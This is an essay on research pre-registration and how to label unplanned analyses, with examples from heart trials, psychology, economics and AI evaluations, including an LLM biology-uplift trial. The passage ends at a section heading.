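*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large heart disease trials of drugs and dietary supplements, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%). The later teams had all registered their trials before publishing, which none of the earlier teams had done.

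Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If those teams had been free to choose their primary outcome after seeing the results, the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

Some other explanations fit the evidence poorly. Researchers compared the treatment with a placebo about equally often in both periods, and nearly all trials of this size are published, so unpublished failures can't account for much. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add, and the agency had become more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design can't show that registration caused the change.

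Another reason for doubt is that 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. "Registered" here means registered before publication, which could be years after the trial began.

| Trials | Number | Significant benefit on primary outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Published before 2000 | 30 | 17 |
| Published in 2000 or later, first funded before 2000 | 18 | 1 |
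| Published in 2000 or later, first funded in 2000 or later | 7 | 1 |

The success rate had therefore already fallen sharply among trials that began before the registry existed. Registration could still have stopped those teams from switching outcomes late in the trial, but it can't have shaped their original plans. Some other change during the 1990s probably explains part of the fall.

Comparing trials that ask the same question is fairer. Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016), in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, made this comparison within 67 meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of several trials of one treatment. Teams had registered only 74 of the 322 trials on time, meaning no later than a month after the trial began. The effects were odds ratios, where 1 means no effect and lower numbers mean more benefit. Within the same meta-analysis,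 the odds ratio in the other trials averaged 0.81 times the odds ratio in the trials registered on time. If the trials registered on time gave 0.80, the others would have given about 0.65.

The 95% interval for the 0.81 estimate ran from 0.65 to 1.02, which just includes 1, or no difference. Trial size is the main confounder. The median unregistered trial had 87 participants, while the median trial registered on time had 242, and small trials often report larger effects for reasons unrelated to registration. Dechartres and colleagues had too few trials to separate the effect of registration from that of size. After seeing the result, they chose not to add more trials, because the result would have driven that decision.

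Other comparisons found less of a difference. Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues (2017), in *Association Between Trial Registration and Positive Study Findings*, found little evidence that registered trials reported positive findings more or less often than unregistered ones, even after accounting for when the trials were registered. In *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials*, which covers new cancer drugs, registered trials favoured the drug at least as often as unregistered ones. The paper suggests that teams may have registered trials early when they expected them to go well.

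### Psychology and economics

In psychology, the evidence is much stronger for registered reports than for ordinary registration. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the 71 registered reports published by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

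Even if every hypothesis were true, honestly reported studies with 80% power would give positive results about 80% of the time, not 96%. The ordinary papers must therefore reflect some selection by journals, authors or both, unless psychologists run far more powerful studies than most people believe. The 44% is harder to interpret because, although it is close to the 42.5% in the example above, other mixtures of true and false hypotheses would also produce it. The main confounder is the choice of question. Registered reports may attract hypotheses that are less likely to be true, because a guarantee of publication is most valuable to researchers who expect a null result, such as those repeating a finding they doubt.

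Studies disagree about whether ordinary pre-registration leads to fewer positive results and smaller effects. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) found positive results in 64% of pre-registered publications and 79% of others. The median effect was 0.16 in the pre-registered publications and 0.36 in the others, on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation. Their pre-registered group included some registered reports. Van den Akker and colleagues (2024) compared 193 studies that had earned a badge or prize for pre-registration with 193 related studies that had not been pre-registered. The pre-registered studies had neither fewer positive results nor smaller effects. Vaccaro nevertheless cites that paper among the evidence that pre-registered studies report smaller effects and more null results.

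The pre-registered studies in that comparison had larger samples, which make true effects easier to detect and so raise the share of positive results. If registration also removed some false positives, the overall share could stay the same. A simpler explanation is that registration had little effect because many researchers didn't follow their plans. Claesen and colleagues found that most of the early badge-holders had departed from theirs.

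Economists have tested whether the amount of detail in a registration matters. Brodeur and colleagues (2024) checked nearly 16,000 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals for signs of p-hacking, such as a pile-up of results just past the significance threshold. Registered trials showed about as much p-hacking as unregistered ones, but trials with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less. This fits the forking-paths argument, because a short registry entry leaves most of the analysis choices open. Differences between researchers may again confound the comparison, since someone who takes the trouble to write a complete plan may be careful in other ways.

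### Who chooses to register

Registered findings could be more reliable simply because careful teams are more likely to register. Suppose there are equal numbers of careful and careless teams, and that 10% of the careful teams' findings and 40% of the careless teams' findings are false, whether or not they register. If 80% of the careful teams and 20% of the careless teams register, 16% of registered findings will be false, compared with 34% of unregistered ones, even though registering made no team's findings more reliable. Readers could still use registration as a sign of quality, but forcing the careless teams to register would not improve their findings and would make registration less useful for telling the two groups apart.

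Self-selection can also hide a benefit of registration. If drug companies mostly register trials of promising drugs, registered trials will report many successes even if registration has prevented some false ones. Self-selection can therefore make registration look more or less effective than it is, and adjusting for sample size or funding removes only the part of the bias that those variables explain.

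When a journal or a government requires everyone to register, researchers no longer choose whether to do so, but the comparison is then between studies from before and after the requirement, as it was for the heart trials. A conference could avoid both problems by requiring plans from a random half of the teams that propose a study, then trying to replicate a sample of the findings from each half. The replications would also measure reliability directly, which a count of positive results does not.

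The evidence is stronger for registered reports and detailed plans than for a registry entry alone. None of the comparisons here supports a precise estimate of how many false findings registration prevents.

### What machine-learning researchers did with a plan

AI research offers much less evidence. Some registered evaluations have confirmed a prediction, as Cacioli's did for repetition, and others have produced null results, as Cochran and colleagues' did for transcription prompts. These few examples can't show whether registered AI papers report fewer positive results than unregistered ones. Scheel and colleagues' method of counting positive results would be awkward to apply, because many AI papers state no hypothesis and most benchmark papers, according to a survey Arawjo cites, report no statistics. Researchers would first have to define a positive result.

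The early evidence is about how researchers behave when they pre-register. Hofman and colleagues watched six machine-learning researchers, all doctoral students, use the team's pre-registration form, which is completed once before training and again before testing. Jessica Hullman describes the study in *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*. The participants tried to predict depression among American teenagers from a 2016 survey of high-school students. They had to choose what counted as depression, which answers to predict it from, how to transform the data and how to score the result. Several needed reminders to be specific about the last two, presumably because they usually make those choices as they go.

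At the end, the researchers asked what else the students might have tried if their model had done worse than expected on the test set. Half described steps that would have compromised the result unless fully reported, such as adjusting the model's settings and testing it again on the same data. Suppose the test set holds 1,000 teenagers and the model's true accuracy is 80%, which gives a standard error of about 1.3 points. If a student tests ten equally good versions and reports the best, the reported accuracy will average about 2 points too high when the versions' errors are unrelated. The inflation is smaller when the versions make many of the same mistakes, as they usually do, but a paper might announce a 2-point gain as an improvement.

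The students gave these answers even though the researchers had explained the purpose of registration during the same session. Hullman concludes that specifying parts of a study in advance may not be enough to prevent overfitting. Five of the six saw some value in the form, but they had different ideas of how it helped. One realised that his earlier work on the behaviour of transformers, the networks behind language models, would have been hard to register because it was exploratory. Another kept finding ways to cheat, such as claiming not to have trained a model yet. Hullman calls registration an honour system and warns against treating it as a stamp of good science.

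The study had six students and no comparison group, so it can't show that the form improved anyone's results. The answers about retesting were also hypothetical, but they suggest that well-trained people would reuse a test set without thinking of it as misconduct. The form's second stage is meant to prevent such reuse.

### Objections from cost and shared code

Horton and colleagues objected that registration adds little when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro argues that researchers need some other restraint once money no longer limits them, and she also compares such experiments to meta-analysis. Reanalysing published studies costs almost nothing, and anyone can do it repeatedly with different rules about which studies to include. Because those rules leave so much room for choice, researchers now widely endorse PROSPERO, a registry for such reviews. The comparison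 shows that researchers in other fields have thought registration worthwhile for cheap research, but not that PROSPERO has made reviews more accurate.

The objection also applies to fewer studies than it first appears to. A language model can answer a short questionnaire in thirty seconds for a dollar, but Xu and Chen's prompt searches ran for 53 hours, and Orchinik and Rand recruited 3,208 people. When an experiment does cost that little, a team can easily comply. After an afternoon of trying fifty versions, it can register the one it believes in and run it on fresh questions for another dollar.

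Vaccaro again argues that a rerun doesn't reveal the versions that researchers dropped, this time in response to the view that AI research already has a better safeguard in published code that anyone can rerun. Outsiders could in principle try the alternatives themselves, and with cheap models this is a real advantage that psychology never had. But Vaccaro argues that this checking often doesn't happen, because reviewers have deadlines and the model provider's fees add up. The original researchers already know which versions they tried, and it takes them far less time and money to report them.

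Shared code and a registered plan help readers check for different problems, and a team can supply both. Readers could have used the code to discover the shifting p-value that Young and Matthews found in their own analysis. If a team tried a warning in fifteen prompts and it worked in only one, readers could learn this only from a record of the attempts.

Vaccaro also accepts the complaint that any single registered setup is arbitrary. With so many possible models, prompts and settings, a confirmed result may hold only for the combination the team registered. Registering several variants broadens the study's claim, but only to those variants. She answers the objection that registration favours significance tests by arguing that a plan can just as well name a quantity to estimate or a measure of predictive accuracy.

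### Whether it suits AI research

Odd Erik Gundersen, a computer scientist at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, surveyed the 20 top-ranked AI journals and found that 18 encouraged authors to share code and data, but none accepted registered reports. More than 250 journals in other fields accepted them at the time.

Gundersen rejected several excuses for this. He answered the claim that AI research is mostly theoretical by citing an earlier survey he co-wrote, which found that 81% of papers at the top AI conferences reported experiments. He disputed the claim that the field is already rigorous by pointing to work on recommendation systems, reinforcement learning and image generation in which other researchers could not reproduce reported advances. He also argued that competition makes the problem worse, because many teams chase the same impressive result and publish only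 when they get it.

Gundersen took the practical difficulties more seriously. A registered report requires a hypothesis to test, so the format does not suit theory or the exploratory work that produces hypotheses. Reviewing the plan takes time, and someone else may publish a researcher's new idea first. Most AI research appears at annual conferences with a single deadline, which leaves no room for two rounds of review. A conference with several deadlines a year could accept the plan at one and the results at a later one, but it would have to decide what to do with teams that never finished. Gundersen concluded that journals should offer the format and did not press conferences to do so.

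Slow review is a serious problem for evaluations of particular models, because a model may be out of date before reviewers approve the plan. Thomas and colleagues suggest registering a study for a model that does not exist yet. Reviewers could then criticise the plan before the model's release, and the team could run the study the day it appeared. This works for questions that make sense for any model, such as whether a warning reduces sycophancy, but not for questions about one model's odd behaviour.

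One objection to pre-registration in Søgaard and colleagues' dialogue is that the data usually exist already. This mostly doesn't apply to evaluations, because a model's responses are new. But a team that has used the same questions on earlier models will have a good idea of which questions produce an effect, so it should at least list those earlier runs in its plan.

In *Merits and Limits of Preregistration for Visualization Research*, Besançon, Nosek and colleagues (2024) report a panel discussion from a neighbouring field, among researchers who design and study data graphics. They judge that registration is probably worthwhile for controlled experiments and for benchmarks of a system's or algorithm's performance, and less clearly so for design work. One panellist, Miriah Meyer, worried that registration could do harm by imposing the standards of hypothesis testing on research with other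 aims.

As a playful demonstration, Besançon and colleagues registered a plan to have a language model summarise their own panel. They disclosed one change, an extra sentence in the prompt, and found that the summary left out some of the speakers' important arguments. They wrote the rest of the paper by hand. The plan made it easy to see what they did, but following it closely did not produce a good summary.

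### A registry for AI safety experiments

Some researchers want registration more to publicize failed experiments than to prevent p-hacking. In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, Scher proposed a registry linked to a venue that would publish results whether or not a method worked. If three groups have already tried a way of detecting deception in models and failed, a fourth would benefit from knowing that before spending months on it. Scher also thought that automated researchers might one day read thousands of small negative results that no person would have time to read.

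Most of the post is about the drawbacks. Others learn very little from a failed experiment if the team ran it badly, so competent people would have to review the entries, and they may have better uses for their time. Companies would keep some of their work private. Listing dangerous research would advertise it, but leaving it out may create a visible gap that points to it. A researcher who registers a study and then decides the result is too dangerous to publish has already revealed something. Writing up failures also takes effort and earns little credit. Scher concluded that the full registry was probably not a good idea, and preferred small grants for writing up negative results, along with public encouragement from well-known researchers.

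The work of registering a study depends partly on how much detail the registry requires. A safety registry could reveal failed studies with only the kind of brief notice that Gelman described, perhaps a few lines per experiment. A secret file with a public hash would not help, because the fourth group could not learn about the three failures from it.

Safety researchers can get a dated record from a general registry such as OSF, but OSF does not promise publication or give other safety researchers a reason to look there. A new journal for the field, *The Alignment Journal*, fills only a little of this gap. The journal, which plans to open submissions to everyone in October 2026, says it wants more negative results. Its examples are mostly theoretical, such as impossibility theorems, counterexamples to claimed guarantees and attempts at a formal theory that failed for a clear reason. It welcomes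 rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in the most advanced systems, but its editors will reject benchmark papers without review, along with evaluations that bring no theoretical or conceptual advance. A well-run study showing that a warning did not reduce sycophancy would probably be in that last group.

While the journal was still in preparation, a reader asked whether it might accept papers based on their experimental setup, before the results were known. One of the organisers, who expected publication bias to affect the journal's foundational topics less than it affects experimental psychology, considered this a low priority and compared it to pre-registering papers in numerical mathematics. The organiser may be right about the papers the journal wants, but evaluators who get a null result still lack the guaranteed outlet that Scher had in mind.

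## Reporting a comparison that was not in the plan

When a registered comparison gives a null result and no journal has committed to publishing it, researchers have a strong reason to look for something else in the data, and they will often find it. In the sycophancy study, someone noticed that model B flattered users less on medical questions, although the team had not planned to compare topics. Suppose the 200 questions cover eight topics and that B, without the warning, flattered the user on 3 of the 30 medical questions (10%) and 53 of the other 170 (31%), which gives p = 0.02.

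The counts are facts about those 200 answers, whether or not the team planned the comparison. The team may report them, suggest an explanation and use them to design another study. It can't use p = 0.02 to claim that B flatters users less on medical questions in general, because that figure isn't adjusted for the seven other topics or the other patterns the team might have noticed. The medical result also can't replace the registered one. If the warning had no detectable effect, the team has to report that first and just as prominently.

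### Four choices and their wording

The team can leave the comparison alone, describe it, test it openly or pretend to have planned it.

| Choice | Wording | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it untested | "We did not plan to compare topics and make no claim about them." | Nothing about topics |
| Describe it without a test | "B flattered the user on 3 of 30 medical questions and 53 of 170 others. We did not plan this comparison and have not tested it." | The difference occurred in this sample |
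| Test it and label it exploratory | "After seeing the results, we compared each of the eight topics with the rest. The largest difference was for medical questions (10% against 31%, unadjusted p = 0.02)." | The difference is worth testing on new questions |
| Present it as planned | "As predicted, B flattered users less on medical questions (p = 0.02)." | A prediction passed a test, which is false |

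Leaving a comparison untested makes sense when there is too little data to answer the question, or when the test would involve many choices that the team can no longer make without knowing the results. But if the paper includes a table of results by topic, readers will make the comparison themselves, with less information than the team has.

If the team describes the difference without testing it, they avoid quoting an error rate that doesn't apply. They still need to word it as a result about the sample, such as "B flattered the user on 3 of 30 medical questions", rather than a claim about the model, such as "B is more cautious about medical questions". Without a p-value, readers also have no measure of noise. A 95% interval (here about 4 to 31 points) helps a little, but it doesn't account for the team having chosen this comparison because the difference was large.

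Testing and labelling the comparison is usually the most useful choice, provided the label is specific. "Exploratory" alone is ambiguous, because teams sometimes register exploratory analyses in advance. A better label includes when the team chose the comparison and how many others it looked at. Adding "unadjusted" shows that the team has not corrected the p-value for the other comparisons.

The psychologist Norbert Kerr named the fourth choice HARKing in 1998. The team could open its paper with a paragraph on why developers train models to be careful about medicine, cite earlier work on the subject, and then report the medical result as though the introduction had led to it. Readers would assume that the hypothesis came first, even without an outright lie such as "as predicted". The explanation might still be correct, and the team can offer it in the discussion, after a sentence such as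 "We did not expect this result."

HARKing also tends to hide failed predictions. If the paper is now about medical questions, the warning that had no effect looks like a minor detail of the method, and the team may leave it out. Other researchers will then test the same warning.

### Where the label has to appear

Most people who hear about a study read only its title, its abstract, one figure or somebody else's summary. Few of them will see a note in an appendix saying that a comparison was unplanned, so that note has to appear wherever the claim does.

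*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) reports a pre-registered experiment in which native and non-native English speakers wrote metaphors. Some worked alone, some received ideas from a language model, and some used a model only to polish their own ideas. When a model supplied the ideas, the writers' metaphors became more alike. Dong and Yakura then had models imitate the writers, using details of their backgrounds, and every simulated set of metaphors was less varied than every human set.

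The words "cannot simulate" in the title are based on that second result, which was not pre-registered. Dong and Yakura disclose this in the introduction and the results, but in the abstract they describe the experiment as pre-registered and then turn to the simulations without saying that those were not. Starting that sentence with "In simulations that we did not pre-register" would have fixed this. It would hardly have weakened the paper, because they had tried several models, languages and levels of randomness to try to make the simulated writers more varied, which would have counted against their conclusion.

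Without AI, the non-native writers produced more varied metaphors than the native writers, but when a model supplied the ideas, the gap was no longer significant. In the abstract, Dong and Yakura accurately call the advantage "undetectable" in that condition, but in the introduction they write that AI ideas "erased" it. To support that claim, they would need to show that the gap differed between the two conditions, and their test of that difference gave p = 0.284.

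The other finding is that non-native writers who chose to work with the AI in their own language produced the most varied metaphors. Dong and Yakura registered this comparison as exploratory and call the evidence "directional rather than definitive" in the results, but the abstract reports the finding without either qualification. The comparison is also not randomised, because the writers chose their language themselves.

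Some researchers label the planned results instead. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measures how well 19 language models could change the political opinions of 76,977 people. Persuasion rose by 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in a model's scale, an estimate the researchers mark as their "pre-registered specification". When they split the models by how they were trained, the increase was 1.83 points among models the researchers had trained in a uniform way and 0.32 among models that companies had trained by their own methods. The researchers tested the difference between these two estimates directly, which is good practice, but they don't say in this passage whether they had planned the split, so a reader has to check the plan to find out.

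Labelling every result avoids this uncertainty. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) tested whether language models work out intermediate sums internally before writing an answer. In one experiment, he replaced part of a model's internal state with the state from a similar problem, and in 8% of cases the model gave the other problem's answer. In a later analysis, he traced most of this effect to the equals sign just before the answer. He calls that analysis post hoc in both the abstract and the introduction. He marks other studies as pre-registered or exploratory in the table captions, and lists the status of every analysis in an appendix.

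Such a list is valuable in a paper with dozens of analyses because it also covers the awkward cases. Shalev Merin had registered one test of whether a model's internal state depends on the operation in the problem (addition or subtraction). The test failed on a case where it should have succeeded. He diagnosed the fault in an analysis that he labels exploratory, wrote a new version of the test, and settled its details before trying it on fresh cases. One of the models meant for those trials turned out not to be accurate enough at the task, so he replaced it with another. He discloses this too, and says that he had settled the new test's details before he replaced the model.

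### A biology trial with a null primary outcome

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) contains almost every kind of result that needs a label. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks, most of them steps in a simplified, low-risk version of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, while the others had the internet with language models blocked.

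The researchers registered the trial before the participants started, and registered a fuller analysis plan after the study had begun but before unblinding. In that plan they replaced the original test with one better suited to small numbers of successes. Because they were still blinded, they could not have chosen the new test to favour either group.

| Result | Status | Models and internet | Internet only | Statistic |
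|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | Planned, primary | 5.2% | 6.6% | P = 0.759 |
| Succeeded at cell culture, all participants | Planned, secondary | 68.8% | 55.3% | P = 0.059 |
| Succeeded at cell culture, full attenders | Planned, supporting | 79.7% | 62.5% | P = 0.025 |
| Time to succeed at cell culture | Planned, exploratory | 33 days | 39 days | P = 0.02 |
| Success at a "typical" task, from a pooled model | Post hoc | | | 1.42 times as high (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

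The primary outcome gives no sign of a benefit from models. Four people succeeded with models and five without. The tests of success were one-sided, so a P of 0.759 means the difference slightly favored the group without models.

Finding no sign of a benefit is weaker than finding no benefit, and how much weaker depends on whether the effect is measured as a difference or a ratio. Hong and colleagues had expected models to raise the completion rate from 18.8% to 40.4%, a gain of 21.6 points. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to 6.9 points, which rules out a gain that large. But the expected rate was also 2.1 times as high, and the interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial can't exclude a doubling from a very low starting point. They acknowledge that the trial had little statistical power because so few people succeeded in either group.

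The result for cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing) was planned, so it isn't post hoc, but it still doesn't establish that models help. It is one of four secondary outcomes, and Hong and colleagues didn't correct for multiple tests because each task involves a different skill. That is a fair argument for reporting four separate conclusions, but it is less convincing when the abstract describes the task with the smallest P-value as the most notable. A Bonferroni correction for four tests would set the threshold at 0.0125, and neither 0.059 nor 0.025 would pass.

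The smaller of these P-values comes from the 128 participants who met the attendance requirement, nearly all of whom came to every session. Leaving out the others changes the question from whether access to models helps to whether it helps people who keep attending. It also weakens the protection that randomisation gives, because whether someone stays may depend on which group they are in. Similar numbers dropped out of the two groups (13 and 12), which is reassuring. Even so, a two-sided test on the same 128 participants would have given a P-value of about 0.05.

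In their discussion, Hong and colleagues write that access to models "did improve" performance at cell culture. "May have improved" would fit the evidence better. The time result also suggests an improvement, but it comes from the same people doing the same task, so it adds less evidence than an independent result would.

The researchers built the pooled model after seeing how few people had succeeded. It assumes that language models have related but not identical effects on the five tasks, and it allows for differences in participants' skill. This moves each task's estimate towards the average of all five. Since the group with language models did better on four tasks, the estimate for the fifth rises. The ratio of success rates for completing the three core tasks is 0.79 in the raw data and 1.32 in the pooled model.

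Pooling is a sensible way to use limited data, and the researchers did it carefully. They compared four models by how well each predicted data left out of the fitting, a criterion that doesn't favour large effects, and report that all four gave broadly similar pooled estimates. But they chose to pool after the planned analyses had proved uninformative, and the interval includes a fall in success of about a quarter as well as a rise to 2.6 times the original rate. The result suggests that a modest benefit is more likely than harm and helps in choosing the size of the next trial, but it doesn't justify the claim that language models make novices 1.4 times as successful.

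Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into steps. For 21 of the 22 steps, the share of people who completed the step was larger in the group with models. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody can complete the fifth step of a task without completing the fourth, so the same few people are counted repeatedly. The five whole tasks are closer to independent, and if models made no difference, the group with models would still lead on at least four of them about 19% of the time.

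The labels in the paper are good but incomplete. In the abstract, Hong and colleagues call the pooled model post hoc. In the next sentence they report that participants with AI models progressed further through the tasks, but they don't call this finding exploratory, although they do in the discussion. They also plot the pooled estimates beside the planned results in one figure, using different colours. The caption describes the pooled model but doesn't mention that it was unplanned, so anyone who copies the figure into a talk will lose that information.

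### How others described the trial

*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* is a one-page summary for general readers by Active Site, the research organisation that ran the trial. It gives the primary result correctly, then puts the "best estimate" of the effect at between 0.69 and 2.4 times. These are the rounded limits from a model that Active Site's own paper labels as post hoc, but the summary doesn't mention the model. A reader would naturally take them for the uncertainty in the primary result, whose interval starts much lower, at 0.24.

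A member of the trial team, writing for METR (2026), reports "signs of helpfulness at individual steps" and no significant effect on the three core tasks together. This is a fair one-sentence summary, and it could be a model for others if it put the primary result first. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Llms Show 69% Cell Culture Success for Novices* does worse. It reports the null result, but its headline takes its number from a secondary outcome and leaves out the 55% who succeeded without a language model.

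*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports only the primary outcome, which 77 forecasters and experts predicted before the results were known. The median predictions were 12% success without models and 27% with them. In their summary, Parry and colleagues describe the 27% as a forecast of how much models would "improve performance", but it is the forecast success rate of people who had models. The two medians are only 15 percentage points apart. Citing a registered outcome is safer than citing an unplanned one, but the reader still needs both groups' figures.

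These descriptions matter because people act on them. Parry and colleagues questioned 65 of the forecasters again after telling them the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused disease outbreak, and nine raised it. If they had heard only about cell culture, or only that models made novices 1.4 times as successful, more of them might have raised their estimates.

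### Declining to make the comparison

*Does the way we write a theory change the program*, a single-author preprint by Panossian (2026), gives an example of an unplanned comparison left untested. It reports a trial called SPECFORM. Psychologists usually state their theories in words, and anyone who turns such a theory into a working program has to fill in many gaps. Panossian gave two language models the same statements, either as connected prose or as explicit instructions on what to hold fixed, what to change and in which direction the output should move. The trial tested whether the instructions would make the two models write programs that behaved more alike.

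The trial had two registered stages. Panossian changed one input to the programs at a time in the first stage, and two together in the second to test whether the effect of one depended on the other. Each stage had to meet 27 criteria under two methods of calculation, which made 108 checks. The programs passed 19 of them, and both stages failed.

On one measure, the explicit instructions brought the two models' programs closer together in the second stage. Under one method of calculation, the p-value was below 0.0025, the Bonferroni threshold for the trial's 20 tests. Under the other, the p-value was 0.028 and the effect was about a tenth as large. In the first stage, the smallest of ten p-values was 0.059.

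Panossian writes that "nothing here establishes" a difference between the stages, since no comparison between them was registered or run. Many authors would have written that explicit instructions help with combinations of inputs but not with single ones. Panossian's conclusion is correct, because finding a significant result in one stage but not the other does not test the difference between them, as the earlier example with models A and B showed.

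A test labelled as exploratory would also have been legitimate. For each of the trial's 16 blocks, Panossian could have calculated the effect of the instructions in each stage and subtracted one from the other, then reported the average of the 16 differences with an interval. Readers will compare the stages anyway, and an estimate of the difference would help them do that better than two p-values would.

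There are also good reasons for leaving the test out. Panossian had no registered method for comparing the stages, so he would have had to choose one after learning which stage had moved. That choice would probably have decided the answer, because the two existing methods already give estimates of the effect that differ tenfold. A given reduction in distance also may not mean the same thing when one input changes as when two do. Showing the 16 pairs of effects without a test might have been the best compromise. Panossian has released both datasets, so others can still do this.

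He took similar care over the labels in the data files. An automatic field marks the second stage "INVALID" because he had to repeat three runs after a local time-out that didn't affect the data. A table in the paper separates this flag from the scientific verdict so people who reuse the data won't confuse the two.

When a registered test fails, researchers can be tempted to make a different unplanned claim, that what they were looking for doesn't exist. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) asked whether a language model that picks one route through a simple symbolic world also represents the routes it rejects. He trained a probe, a small program that tries to read such information from the model's internal activity, and tested it once on data he had kept sealed. The probe got both worlds in a pair right, as the test required, in 2% of 293 pairs. A simpler method that used only the text and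 the model's choice did so in 19.5%.

Sion then explored why in an analysis called H1b. He labels it exploratory in the abstract, which is necessary because readers could otherwise take the name to mean a second registered hypothesis. He found that once a probe had identified the chosen route, it could work out the rejected one by elimination, so success would not have shown that the model represented the alternative. In a redesigned test that ruled this out, the probe was right 52.1% of the time (p = 0.18), compared with 50% for guessing.

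Sion doesn't conclude from these results whether models represent the routes they reject. In the failed test, Sion detected nothing with one probe in one set of worlds. Claiming that models don't represent those routes would require a separate plan, with a smallest effect worth finding and evidence that the probe could have detected it.

### A retraction over a wrong label

In November 2023, *Nature Human Behaviour* published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, by John Protzko and colleagues. His co-authors included well-known advocates of pre-registration such as Brian Nosek and Leif Nelson. Four laboratories had discovered 16 new effects and then repeated one another's experiments, and 86% of the repetitions gave significant results in the expected direction. The team attributed this rate to practices such as large samples and pre-registration,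 and said it had pre-registered its analyses, including those for the project as a whole.

The individual experiments had registered plans, but the analysis supporting the claim in the title did not. Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer pointed this out after examining the project's records, and the journal retracted the paper in September 2024. In the notice, the editors upheld concerns that the authors had misstated the hypotheses the project was designed to test, wrongly described the measures and analyses supporting the main claim as pre-registered, chosen outcomes and analyses with knowledge of the data, and left some data and analyses unreported.

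All the authors agreed to the retraction because of the incorrect statements about pre-registration, but disputed the other concerns. The editors invited them to submit a new manuscript. The dispute leaves open whether the 86% figure was a fair summary of the experiments.

The mistake is easy to make in any project that combines several studies, because a team can register every experiment without registering the analysis that pools them. Hong and colleagues, for example, had planned to test each task but not to combine all five in one model. They called the pooled model post hoc and were able to publish it without difficulty. If Protzko and colleagues had included a similar statement, they would have removed the one fault that both they and the editors acknowledged, though not the editors' other objections.

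## Judging how far to believe an unplanned finding

Suppose two teams run the sycophancy study and get identical transcripts. The first team had predicted in writing, a month earlier, that model B would flatter users less on medical questions. The second team noticed the pattern while scrolling through its results. Both find the same gap between medical questions and the rest (10% against 31%, p = 0.02), and both suggest that B's developer trained it to be careful about medicine. Writing down a prediction does not change how B treats medical questions, so it isn't obvious why anyone should believe the first team more.

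Philosophers argued about this long before researchers registered studies. They say a theory accommodates data if someone used them to build it, and otherwise predicts them. *State of the field*, a survey of the debate, describes a scientist who gathers her data first and then pretends to have predicted them. Most people feel that she has cheated, and one philosopher compared such a lie to fabricating results. Yet her data are genuine, so either the feeling is mistaken or accommodated data really do support a theory less than predicted data do.

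Dellsén (2025) writes in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* that early writers commonly distinguished prediction from accommodation by whether the hypothesis came before the data, while others ask whether the scientist designed the hypothesis to fit the data. Under the second definition, a registration date is only indirect evidence that a finding was predicted, though often good evidence.

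### Could the procedure have exposed a mistake?

The philosopher Deborah Mayo holds that a result supports a claim only if the procedure would probably have given a less favourable result if the claim were false. She calls such a test severe. Mayo (2026) explains in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* that the severity of a properly run significance test is one minus the p-value. The team that predicted the medical effect had a 2% chance of seeing so large a difference if B treats medical questions like any others, so its claim passed with severity 0.98.

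The second team would have reported whichever topic stood out. If no topic differs, the chance that at least one of eight comparisons gives a p-value of 0.02 or less is about 1 − 0.98⁸ = 15%, and the severity falls to 0.85. If the team would have been just as interested in model A, or in answers given with the warning, there were 32 comparisons and the chance rises to 48%. These figures are approximate because they treat the comparisons as independent, which they aren't quite.

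Mayo's complaint is about the study at hand, in which the search did a poor job of telling a real effect from an accidental one. This is her reply to the common objection that error rates describe a long run of studies and have no bearing on any single one.

On Mayo's account, when a hypothesis was specified does not matter in itself, and some searches do no harm. Suppose the police compare DNA from a crime scene with a million profiles, and each comparison has a one-in-a-billion chance of a false match. The chance of any false match across the whole search is one in a thousand, so a match is strong evidence even though nobody suspected that person beforehand. Mayo once identified the kind of car that had dented her 1976 Camaro by looking for a tail fin that fitted the dent. She used the dent both to form the hypothesis and to test it, but hardly anything else could have left that shape.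 In 1919, astronomers similarly used the same eclipse photographs to form and check an explanation for why one set was blurred.

Some unplanned findings in AI evaluations can be observed directly. Young and Matthews had not registered a plan, but they could see that most of the models that gave invalid responses had run out of tokens, so predicting this in advance would have added little.

In *The value of preregistration for psychological science*, Lakens (2019) draws on Mayo's account to argue that the purpose of registration is to let other people judge how severe a test was. He accepts that registering a test doesn't make it severe. For example, a team could register the prediction that at least one of its 32 topic comparisons will give p below 0.05. If B treated all topics alike, this prediction would still come true about 81% of the time, but anyone who read the plan could see that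 the test was too weak for its success to mean anything.

### Was the hypothesis fitted to noise?

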